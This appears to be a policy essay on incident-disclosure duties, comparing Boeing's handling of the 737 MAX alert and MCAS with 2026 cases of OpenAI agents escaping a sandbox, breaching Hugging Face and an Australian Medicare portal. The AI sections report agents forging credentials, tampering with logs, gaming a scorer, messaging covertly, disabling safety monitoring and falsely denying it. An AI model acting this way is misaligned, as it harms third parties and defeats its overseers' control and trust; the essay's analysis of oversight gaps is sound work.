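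A report from Convair, which built the door, might not have prevented the crash. After Windsor, the NTSB recommended changes to the door and to the venting of the cabin floor, but the FAA let McDonnell Douglas deal with the door through voluntary service bulletins instead of issuing an airworthiness directive. The aircraft that crashed also lacked a modification that the manufacturer's records showed as complete. But the FAA had based its decision to allow voluntary bulletins on the manufacturer's confidence in the repair. It did not know that the engineer in charge of the work at Convair expected the repair to fail, and learning this in the 20 months before the crash could have changed its decision.

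## The 737 MAX alert that Boeing judged was not a safety issue

Boeing appears to have misjudged the MD-11 bearings, but it may have been right that a cockpit alert on the 737 MAX was not a safety issue, and the FAA later agreed. Even so, Boeing kept delivering aircraft that it knew did not match the design the FAA had approved, and it told neither the agency nor the airlines until a 737 MAX had crashed. The aviation rule probably did not require Boeing to tell them.

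### How the alert stopped working

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. If the angle gets too steep, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. The 737 MAX measures this angle with a sensor on each side of the cockpit. The Angle of Attack Disagree alert is a message on the pilots' display that should appear when the two sensors differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, which suggests that one has failed. Boeing made the alert standard on the previous generation of 737s in 2006, after a customer asked for it, and kept it for the MAX. A separate dial showing the angle was optional, and fewer than one in five MAX aircraft delivered before the first crash had the dial.

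*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the fullest account of how the standard alert came to depend on the optional dial. In January 2014, at the end of a review with its software supplier, now called Collins Aerospace, Boeing asked for the two features to be linked. Collins later noticed that the requirements were unclear, and in November Boeing decided that the alert should work on its own. Collins delivered software that did this.

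In May 2015 Boeing reported a different fault, in which the alert could appear while the display was already flagging a sensor's data as invalid. Collins corrected that in July by making the software check for the dial before it showed the alert, which disabled the alert on every aircraft without a dial. Boeing retested the software, confirmed that the reported fault was gone, and accepted the new version without noticing the side effect. In May 2019 Boeing said publicly that the software delivered to it had linked the alert to the dial. That was accurate, but Boeing had asked for the same link in 2014 and had tested and accepted the version that restored it.

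### A notice that Boeing never sent

The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017, and airlines began flying it in May. In August, Boeing's tests showed that the alert did not work on more than 80 percent of the aircraft. Boeing sent Collins a problem report and held a review, in which systems engineers, pilots and specialists in crew procedures concluded that the fault did not make the aircraft unsafe. Boeing postponed the repair to a software update planned for 2020, when it expected the MAX 10, a new version of the aircraft, to enter service. Boeing later said that it had "followed its standard process", according to AIN's *Boeing Describes Why Max Did Not Carry Disagree Alert* (2019).

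One of the people who agreed to the delay was an authorized representative, a Boeing employee whom the FAA allows to do certification work on its behalf. That representative knew about the fault more than a year before the FAA did. Boeing has said its senior leaders learned of it only after the crash.

Boeing's *737 MAX Updates* (2019) argues that the alert was unnecessary because no checklist depended on it and pilots fly by their airspeed, attitude and altitude displays and by the stick shaker, which vibrates the controls when a stall is near. This is a good argument for the earlier 737. On the MAX, however, the sensors that triggered the alert also fed the MCAS software, and false data from one sensor was enough to make the software push the nose down. A failed sensor was therefore more dangerous on the MAX, and an alert that pointed to one was more useful. Boeing's statement about the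 alert does not discuss this.

Some Boeing staff wanted to tell pilots. On 5 October 2017, one wrote "I still think we need a bulletin" to let pilots know what they might be missing. A colleague preferred a Fleet Team Digest, which tells airlines about problems on aircraft in service, reasoning that the fault was not a safety issue and crews had no procedure for it. Boeing prepared the digest but never sent it. John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's commercial aircraft division, told the committee in 2019 that he was not sure why Boeing had not notified its customers.

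In August 2018, a year after the discovery, Boeing gave the Indonesian airline Lion Air a pilots' manual that still described and pictured a working alert. The alert did not work on Lion Air's aircraft because the airline had not bought the dial. Boeing had an explanation for delaying the repair, but it has never given a good reason for leaving the manual wrong.

### The Lion Air crash and the risk rating

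On 28 October 2018 mechanics in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a reconditioned sensor that was wrong by 21 degrees. Neither the Florida company that had repaired the sensor nor the test after installation caught the error. On the next flight the faulty data set off MCAS. The crew saw warnings that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. They regained control by cutting power to the motor that moved the horizontal stabilizer, reportedly on the advice of an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and landed in Jakarta. The following day the same aircraft, flown by another crew, crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

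The error was about twice what should have triggered the alert. Indonesian investigators concluded that the lack of an alert made the crew less aware of what was happening, and that a working one might have helped mechanics find the fault before the final flight. The effect on the mechanics probably mattered more, because the pilots already had several warnings to deal with. The captain who landed in Jakarta reported only some of the symptoms, and an alert about the sensors would have given the mechanics a direct clue.

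A report to the FAA in 2017 would have led to a working alert on this aircraft only if the FAA had also insisted on an earlier repair, and its later view of the risk makes that doubtful.

Boeing told the FAA about the fault in November 2018. That month it also warned pilots about false sensor data and listed the alert as one sign of it on aircraft with the optional dial. On 6 December a Boeing safety review board confirmed that the missing alert was not a safety issue. In February 2019 the FAA's own Corrective Action Review Board found that it "did not represent an unsafe condition". The FAA later described the rating as "low risk" but said earlier communication with airlines would have helped reduce confusion, according to IndustryWeek's *Boeing Held Off for Months on Disclosing Cockpit Alert Change* (2019).

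The FAA board's finding is the strongest evidence in Boeing's favour, because it came after a crash that began with a faulty sensor. But by then the FAA had issued an emergency directive warning pilots about the effects of false sensor data, and Boeing had moved up the repair. The board was therefore assessing a smaller risk than the one pilots had unknowingly faced since 2017.

The House committee did not really contest the rating, and accepted that Boeing's actions "may not have directly jeopardized the safety of any aircraft". Its main complaint was that Boeing had knowingly delivered about 200 aircraft that did not match the approved design, and had kept this from the FAA, the airlines and the pilots.

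### Whether Boeing had to report the fault

The aviation rule depends on its list of dangerous occurrences, and the missing alert does not fit any of them well. The item on instruments covers the failure of more than one attitude, airspeed or altitude instrument, but not angle-of-attack instruments. The item on flight controls covers faults that interfere with normal control of the aircraft or make it fly worse. MCAS could have either effect when a sensor failed, whether or not the alert worked.

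Boeing probably had no duty to report the missing alert under the aviation rule. That duty begins only when the manufacturer determines that a problem "could result in" a listed occurrence, and Boeing had determined that the missing alert could not. One could argue that it could, because pilots who do not know that a sensor has failed are more likely to lose control, but the FAA would have struggled to prove that Boeing owed a report.

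The FAA has a better argument under a different regulation, section 183.63, which applies to companies whose staff do certification work on its behalf. According to a Federal Register summary, these companies must notify the FAA of products that do not meet airworthiness requirements. Under the U.S. Code, an aircraft qualifies for an airworthiness certificate only if it conforms to its type certificate and is in condition for safe operation, and a MAX without a working alert did not conform. Boeing could reply that the safety regulations did not require the alert, so its absence did not breach any airworthiness requirement. The FAA did not mention section 183.63 when it later explained its inaction.

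### Why the FAA took no action

In May 2019 Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, told a House hearing that he wasn't happy with how long Boeing had taken to disclose the problem. Associated Press (2019) reported a delay of 13 months, though the committee's dates put it closer to 15. Elwell promised that the FAA would make sure companies reported software anomalies more quickly, but he called this one a maintenance issue, not a critical safety item.

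In July he took a firmer position in a letter to the committee. He wrote that features in an approved design are mandatory in every aircraft built to it, "whether or not they are required for safety". The alert therefore had to be installed and working on every MAX Boeing produced.

The letter amounted to a statement that Boeing had broken FAA regulations. *A malfunctioning 737 Max warning light could cost Boeing millions* (Levin, 2020) reported in February 2020 that the agency was considering civil penalties. Its guidelines allowed $3,000 to just over $34,000 per violation, and the alert was inoperative on more than 300 aircraft, so the total might have been about $1 million to $10 million. Under a 2015 settlement of earlier cases, the FAA could have charged Boeing up to $24 million more if it found that violations had continued.

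At the time, the FAA was willing to penalize similar conduct when the faulty part was structural. FAA (2019) proposed a penalty of $3.9 million, or roughly $29,000 per aircraft, over about 133 aircraft that might have had weakened slat tracks, which guide the movable panels on the front of the wing. It alleged that Boeing had knowingly certified 85 of the aircraft as airworthy after rejecting a supplier's proposal to accept the parts. A wing part that may break is worse than a missing message, which could justify a smaller penalty for the alert but does not explain why there was none, given what Elwell had written.

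Three members of the committee asked the FAA in November 2021 what it had done about the alert. Steve Dickson, then the FAA's administrator, replied in January 2022 that Boeing had followed its approved process for reviewing such faults and classed this one as "non-safety", which had ended the matter. The FAA had taken no action against the Boeing employees who did certification work on its behalf, because they too had followed the process.

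Dickson also wrote that Boeing had told the customers who had chosen the "AOA disagree option", but the alert was not an option. If he meant the dial, Boeing had told only the customers whose alerts worked. Two of the members, Peter DeFazio and Rick Larsen, objected in House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2022) that Boeing had told customers nothing until after the first crash.

The FAA's reply is troubling in general, not only for this alert, because if following an approved process excuses a company for building aircraft that do not match their approved design, the company's classification of a fault decides whether the FAA hears about it. DeFazio and Larsen worried that the lack of enforcement could encourage manufacturers to ignore approved designs. They asked the Department of Transportation's inspector general to review whether the FAA had followed the law and its own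 policies, and to identify any legal obstacle that had stopped the agency from acting.

### How Boeing described MCAS

DeFazio and Larsen's request also covered a more serious matter, how Boeing had presented MCAS to regulators. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to move to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots could not fly the two models interchangeably. MCAS, a new flight control function, put that plan at risk because the FAA might examine it closely and require more training.

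Boeing staff discussed the problem at a 2013 meeting recorded in the company's compliance database. "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", they noted. They agreed to keep using the name MCAS inside the company, but to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function. According to the minutes, if they emphasized that it was new, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They also planned to make a presentation to European regulators fit this description. An authorized representative, whose job was to look after the FAA's interests, approved the plan.

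Boeing told the committee in 2020 that the record showed only that the team had decided to keep the name MCAS. The committee replied that the team had also adopted the plan for describing it externally. It conceded that the description was technically accurate, that no senior officials had attended, and that Boeing had given the FAA information about MCAS, including some that described it as new. The minutes therefore show staff choosing the description least likely to prompt questions, but they do not show that Boeing hid the existence of MCAS from the FAA.

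The description seems to have had that effect. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of Speed Trim that would act only in limited conditions, so FAA engineers did not review it in detail. An international panel of regulators convened by the FAA found that information about MCAS had reached disconnected groups within the agency in fragments. The panel thought that if the FAA's technical staff had known the details, the agency would probably have required a special analysis of the design. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to raise or lower the nose.

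In a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had found the outcome "catastrophic". According to the committee, Boeing did not share this result with the FAA or its customers. In March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

The aviation rule did not require Boeing to report this result either, because it covers defects in products that have left the manufacturer's quality system, and no MAX had been delivered yet. Even after deliveries began, the rule would have required a report only if Boeing determined that MCAS could interfere with normal control of the aircraft. Boeing assumed that pilots would correct any interference in time.

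### The criminal cases

The Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. Under a deferred prosecution agreement made in January 2021, it suspended the charge while the company met certain conditions. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. The department decided against appointing an independent monitor, partly because it considered the misconduct "neither pervasive across the organization" nor the work of many employees. That conclusion looks too generous given the 2013 minutes, which involve several people and identify none of them as technical pilots.

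In October 2021 a grand jury indicted Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot on the 737, on charges of deceiving the FAA about MCAS. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022. In May 2024 the Justice Department said Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge rejected the plea deal that December. The department negotiated a new agreement under which it would not prosecute, and the judge dismissed the charge in November 2025. No court has convicted Boeing or any of its employees over MCAS.

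The FAA cited the criminal investigation as its reason for not investigating individuals itself. Dickson's letter also cited the international panel and a separate committee on certification. DeFazio and Larsen pointed out that the panel had finished in October 2019, before the minutes came to light, and that the committee had not considered the minutes. Agencies commonly wait for prosecutors, but a criminal fraud case does not settle whether a company should have told its regulator more.

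### The disclosure duty that Congress created

Congress addressed that question in December 2020, in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Under Section 105, the FAA must require companies to submit "safety critical information" about large airliners. The requirement applies both to applicants for type certificates and to companies that already hold them. It covers amended certificates, the kind Boeing obtained for the MAX by amending the original 737's certificate, but not supplemental certificates, which approve modifications to an existing design.

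The law lists five kinds of information, and most of them clearly come from the MAX investigations.

| What the company must disclose | Connection with MCAS |
|---|---|
| How any system works, and how it can fail, if it can control the aircraft or change its path or speed without a command from the crew | MCAS is such a system |
| The same details for the autopilot and automatic throttle, including how they show pilots what they are doing | None directly |
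| Any failure or operating condition that the company expects to have a hazardous or catastrophic result | The test pilot's 10-second response might have qualified |
| Any poor handling quality that meets FAA standards only because of added software | This was why Boeing added MCAS |
| A safety assessment of the systems above and of any other whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic | Boeing's assessment did not consider repeated activations |

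The company must then report any newly discovered information, or any change to the design or analysis, that would "materially alter" what it has submitted. In 2024 the FAA proposed a rule to implement this. An applicant would have to submit the information within a year of applying or six months before the date it wants approval, whichever comes first. After that, it would have three business days from discovery to report anything that might undermine a finding that the design complies, an assumption behind that finding, or the FAA's decision about how closely to review the design. Boeing would almost certainly have had to report its decision to let MCAS move the stabilizer more than four times as far as before.

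The most important difference from the aviation rule is what triggers the duty to disclose. The duty begins with discovery, similar to the wording that the FAA abandoned in 1970, when it let manufacturers report only what they "determine". The company's judgement still matters for the third kind of information, which covers only the results that the company "anticipates or has concluded" would follow. But the company must disclose how a system like MCAS works and can fail, no matter how safe it thinks the system is.

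The law also applies regardless of any delegation, such as the one under which a Boeing employee, acting for the FAA, agreed to delay the alert's repair. The FAA therefore proposes that companies send new disclosures to the agency itself, not to staff who act on its behalf. For aircraft already in service, the proposed rule would treat a company as knowing something if any current manager, or any employee involved in certification, knew it. Under that test, Boeing could not defend itself by saying that its senior leaders were unaware of the alert fault. The proposed rule would not require companies to re-examine old designs or interview former employees, so it might do little about knowledge that a company has lost, as Boeing lost its analysis of the 2002 MD-11 failure.

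A company that knowingly violates the duty can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, after notice and a chance for a hearing. In setting the amount, the FAA must consider how long the company knew about the information without disclosing it. The law also requires the FAA to revoke the airline pilot certificate of anyone who knowingly makes a false statement about these matters on a company's behalf. This provision seems aimed at technical pilots.

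The missing alert would probably not have come under the five kinds of information, since it only displayed a message. A better fit is another part of the same law, which bars manufacturers from presenting an aircraft for its first airworthiness certificate if it does not conform to the approved design. The maximum penalty for doing so knowingly is $1 million per aircraft. If this had been the law in 2017, Boeing could have faced penalties of about $200 million for the aircraft it knowingly delivered without a working alert before the Lion Air crash. However, the provision does not require a company to report the fault.

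The FAA has been slow to put the disclosure duty into effect. It issued its first interim policy in November 2023, nearly three years after the Act. A later version, *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information by Applicants* (2025), lapsed on 17 March 2026, and the FAA issued the current one a week later. These notices address applicants and cover only some of the Act's requirements. They may also leave it uncertain whether the penalties apply. Under the law, the FAA must require disclosure, so a company could argue that it cannot violate a requirement the agency has not yet imposed by regulation.

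The FAA said when it proposed the rule that the extra cost would be minimal because companies already submit most of this information. That is probably true, but Boeing had also submitted a good deal about MCAS, in pieces and to different people. The rule's main benefit would be making companies explicitly identify the dangerous parts of their designs and correct that account within days of a change.

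This duty comes closer than any other US aviation rule to covering a product that nobody outside the company uses yet. It applies to test results and design changes while an aircraft is still in development, and it does not depend on a delivery or an accident. It works because the manufacturer has applied for a certificate, so the FAA knows the aircraft exists, and because FAA standards define hazardous and catastrophic failures. A manufacturer that has not yet applied has no obligation to the FAA under this duty, whatever its tests have shown.

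## An unreleased OpenAI model breaks into another company

In July 2026, agents running partly on an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test and into the computers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. (An agent is a program that uses a model to choose its own steps and carries them out with software tools.) Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and five days later OpenAI said that its own agents were. OpenAI does not need anyone's permission to build an AI model for its own research, so no regulator was expecting its test results. US law probably did not require OpenAI to disclose anything, even though this was an actual incident and not just a hazard.

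### The break-in

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. For the test, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, and others on a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI kept them in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service for installing software packages.

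The agents found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to get onto the internet. OpenAI (2026) said in its first account, on 21 July, that the agents then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They broke in with stolen credentials and more unknown flaws, and took answers from the company's production database. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI later found that this cheating had not improved their scores.

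Hugging Face noticed the intruder before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole intrusion and had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with public models or datasets and had told law enforcement. It did not know which model the intruder ran on and was still checking whether customers' data was affected. *The Courtesy Regime*, by the blogger harmoniousdiscourse, summarizes a later timeline from Hugging Face, which recovered about 17,600 separate actions over four and a half days. The only customer data the agents accessed was five datasets connected with the test.

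OpenAI first called the unreleased model "pre-release", which suggested a product on its way to customers. A week later, the company said the model was a research prototype that it had never intended to release and had since deactivated. A law that applied only from release would never have covered this model, however long OpenAI used it. OpenAI also said that its models had used exposed credentials to get into accounts on four other services during the incident, and into a few more accounts during other tests.

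### What OpenAI had seen since May

The trouble began two months before the break-in, while OpenAI was training the prototype. OpenAI disclosed this on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which summarizes a longer technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a message for other agents in the package service | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has said |
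| Late May | Agents reach the internet, which OpenAI had tried to prevent | One internal team, which also saw agents exchanging messages |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents crashes the package service, and OpenAI opens a security incident | The security team, but its leaders did not understand the significance of the messages |
| 8 July | OpenAI rebuilds the service, and agents soon get back onto the internet | Nobody, as far as OpenAI has said |
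| 11–13 July | Agents run their own code inside Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its notice | The public, but not whose agents they were |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and publishes its statement | Everyone |

One team inside OpenAI had therefore seen agents on the internet about six weeks before they entered Hugging Face. The people who handled the July outage blocked one route, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox had also described a danger in memos, but no officer with a duty to tell the NRC received a formal finding.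 A law requiring OpenAI to report such signs might have achieved nothing in May unless it also made staff report them to their superiors.

OpenAI already had automated monitors that would probably have caught the agents, but it had not applied them to these tests. It used them to read the written reasoning of models in many training runs and of most coding agents its staff used. When OpenAI later ran its current monitors on the records, it concluded they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

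Most of what the public knows about the months before July comes from OpenAI. The company asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate how the agents had behaved, and they published a 91-page report. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period leaves out the signs in May and the week after, when agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

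### Four kinds of reportable incident

According to Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, the United States has no single federal law on disclosure aimed at companies such as OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three state laws, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, require developers to report a "critical safety incident" and define the term identically. California's law had been in force since 1 January 2026, but New York's will not take effect until 1 January 2027.

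The definition has four categories.

| Category | What else must be true |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or takes a copy | Death or bodily injury results |
| A catastrophic risk materializes | Harm results from it |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury results |
| A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | This happens outside a test designed to elicit it, and shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

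A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the model must contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

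The Hugging Face breach does not fit any of the three categories that require harm, since nobody was hurt and the cost was far below $1 billion. Oddly, the loss-of-control category covers an incident only if someone is injured, so it excludes this one even though OpenAI did not control what its agents were doing for several days. The aviation rule is stricter, because a manufacturer must report an engine fire even if nobody is hurt.

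Arnold and Llerena call the threshold exceptionally high for a basic report that takes little effort. They also note that if a law requires reports only after mass casualties, the government will learn only what it would already know. Kwon and Casper's complaint that incident reports miss the operations leading up to a failure applies fairly strongly here, because the law may not even cover the failure itself.

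Hugging Face, the victim, may well have had clearer disclosure duties than OpenAI. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches. No comparable rule required OpenAI, which developed the software that did the hacking, to disclose the incident.

### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

The remaining category, deception, does not require an injury. It applies only to frontier models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. OpenAI does not give a figure for the prototype in either of its two accounts, but it describes the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and Arnold and Llerena assume that both models qualify. After going through the remaining conditions, they conclude that OpenAI arguably did not have to report. They wrote in July, and some of the evidence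 that came out in August supports the opposite conclusion.

**Deceptive techniques.** Arnold and Llerena thought this condition was uncertain. The agents had got round their restrictions and used stolen answers, but they might only have been using every available means to solve the task, and nobody had yet said whether they tried to hide what they did. The outside investigators found that they did try to hide it. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that agents spent days trying to trick the test's scoring program into accepting their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. According to OpenAI's own timeline, agents forged administrator credentials on 13 July, which seems clearly deceptive. OpenAI could answer that the agents described their plans openly in their written reasoning, where a monitor could have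 read them, but this is a better argument about intent than about technique.

The deception must also be a means of subverting the developer's controls or monitoring. *The Courtesy Regime* argues that the category does not fit because OpenAI had switched off the relevant controls. OpenAI had switched off the filters against hacking, but the sandbox was still in place, and OpenAI says the models circumvented controls designed to isolate them from the internet. The essay is weaker on the law than on the facts, and lists five categories of incident instead of four.

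A better objection is that the agents got out of the sandbox mainly by exploiting software flaws, which is more like picking a lock than telling a lie. Much of their trickery was aimed at the scoring program, which is not obviously a control. The forged credentials and the attempts to tamper with the logs come closest to what the law describes.

**Outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour.** The law excludes tests designed to elicit this kind of deception, but ExploitGym was designed to see whether agents could hack the software assigned to them. KQED therefore went too far in reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets this condition. OpenAI's August account supports their view, because the agents began exchanging messages during training runs in May, before the tests that led to the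 breach.

Arnold and Llerena think **materially increased catastrophic risk** is the hardest condition to satisfy. They argue that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible consequences of its actions, and that an incident with little financial harm and no injuries is far from 50 deaths. But the law requires an incident to demonstrate increased risk, not to cause harm. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded the developer's control, two types of conduct that the law connects with catastrophe. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that highly capable agents can take dangerous actions that no human directed, so it would be awkward for the company to tell California that the breach revealed no material increase in risk. Its lawyers could still argue that the law gives no baseline for measuring the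 increase.

Given the August evidence, the case for a duty to report looks stronger than it did to Arnold and Llerena, but a company that kept quiet would still not be easy to fine. A cautious company would have reported the incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites Politico's finding that the incident fell outside the state's disclosure rules, so the more common reading is that OpenAI did not have to report it to California.

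If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, California's 15-day reporting deadline would have run out in early August, but the investigators did not publish their findings about the logs until 26 August. Arnold and Llerena's general objection to the law is that a company has to report only once it has the kind of information that a report is supposed to produce. The aviation rule has the same flaw because it relies on what a manufacturer "determines".

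Outsiders also cannot check whether OpenAI filed a report. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests. KQED reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the incident, without saying which ones. California may have received a confidential report that nobody has mentioned. The public learned what it knows about the incident because OpenAI chose to publish it.

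### Summaries of internal risk

SB 53 also requires large developers to report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services even when no incident has occurred. They must send the office summaries of their assessments of whether their own use of a frontier model could lead to a catastrophe, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The office's web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* reproduces the law's wording.

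This is the closest US law comes to requiring a defect report about an unreleased AI model. The developer must report what it has concluded about a hazard even if nothing has gone wrong. Running an unreleased model through a hacking test would probably count as internal use, so the duty appears to cover the prototype too.

The summaries would have done little here. The important information in May and June was that agents had reached the internet and were exchanging messages. The team that saw this had not made its significance clear to the people in charge of security, let alone to whoever writes risk assessments for the state. A nuclear supplier, by contrast, has to evaluate each deviation it finds and keep the evaluation for inspectors. SB 53 calls for a summary of the assessments a company has made, but does not specify how often the company must make them or what they must examine.

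Arnold and Llerena see a perverse incentive in such rules. If a company has to report only when it does a risk assessment, and the assessment has no minimum standard, the company has a reason to do fewer assessments or to do them badly.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. It defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Hugging Face breach does not fit easily into any of these categories.

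The incident fits the Act's code of practice better. Companies can voluntarily sign the code to show that they are complying with the Act, and OpenAI has signed it. The code's reporting timetable has a separate entry for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and cases in which a model's weights leak or the model copies them out by itself. An agent breaking into another company's production systems looks like a cyberattack in the ordinary sense of the word, and the entry does not require injuries.

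*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. It also says that OpenAI disclosed the events to the AI Office. *The Courtesy Regime* argues instead that no law required disclosure, partly because, it says, the European regulation came into force two weeks later. That seems to be a mistake about dates. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began in August 2026.

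It is less certain whether the Act covers a model before its release. Under the code, companies should manage risks throughout a model's life, including its development. But the Act's duties fall on companies that put a model on the EU market, and its preamble suggests that a model used only for internal processes may not count. The Hugging Face case was easier because a released model took part. The prototype drove the main break-in, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private test data into a public dataset. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI could at least have argued that Europe's rules did not apply.

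### The Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent had broken into a government website in Australia three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and nobody noticed at the time. The government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case in November, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) set out the timeline.

The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards. Somebody at OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. On 19 June it tried and failed to get non-public data from Australia's national health statistics agency. It then hacked a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs.

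On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, at an address it keeps for security tip-offs from the public. The email described a vulnerability and what the model had done with it. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, and offered to brief the agency. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it only nine days after the email.

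ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken too long to reveal the breach. The email came 83 days after the break-in, but OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach for about two months. After its staff documented the breach, they took at least another 29 days to send the email. That is slow for notifying the victim of a hack, although the nuclear rule allows a supplier up to 69 days after documenting a fault to tell the NRC. The government was also slow, as its staff took nine days to pass the news to the people responsible for responding.

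OpenAI appears to have sent the email by choice. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law, though the government now hopes to introduce one in 2027. California's definition would not have covered the incident either, because nobody was hurt and the published timeline contains no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI. The exception for tests would not have applied, since the agent had an ordinary research task, but the incident fell outside the definition anyway. In one way, the Medicare case is more worrying than the Hugging Face case, because it happened during routine work rather than a hacking test and the law covered it even less.

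### The cases OpenAI published

The day before OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The public learned of many of these cases at least three months after they happened. No known law required OpenAI to publish any of them.

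On 20 October OpenAI described two other recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

These two cases seem closer than the Hugging Face breach to what the deception category was written for, because an agent interfered with its developer's monitoring and lied about it. But the category applies when a model uses deception *to* subvert monitoring, and this agent seems to have lied only afterwards. The category also requires the agents' behaviour to show materially increased catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's suggestion that they were merely too persistent is an argument that it did not. As with Hugging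 Face, OpenAI might have reported the cases to California in confidence, but the public account was voluntary.

*The Courtesy Regime* reports that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that it had found three cases, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had got into the real systems of outside organizations. This happened because a partner had set up test environments that were supposed to be isolated but were not. Two of the three organizations had not noticed.

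This is probably the best evidence that outsiders cannot rely on victims to raise the alarm. Hugging Face has a capable security team and caught the agents within days, but Services Australia and two of Anthropic's three victims detected nothing, and heard from the developer or not at all. The essay adds that models from an unnamed lab took unsanctioned actions on live networks during a British government evaluation in late July, that this came out only because OpenAI mentioned it while describing what its own models had done, and that the lab had not come forward by early August.

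A short list of disclosures is therefore weak evidence of which companies have had incidents. If anything, it makes the companies that look for problems and publish them seem more dangerous than the rest. Meta has since published incidents of its own. Some critics suspect that the disclosures are partly advertising, because a model that can break into a well-defended company must be powerful. The suspicion is fair, though OpenAI could be candid and also welcome the publicity. This is a reason to require companies to report incidents whether or not the reports make them look good.

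### What has happened since

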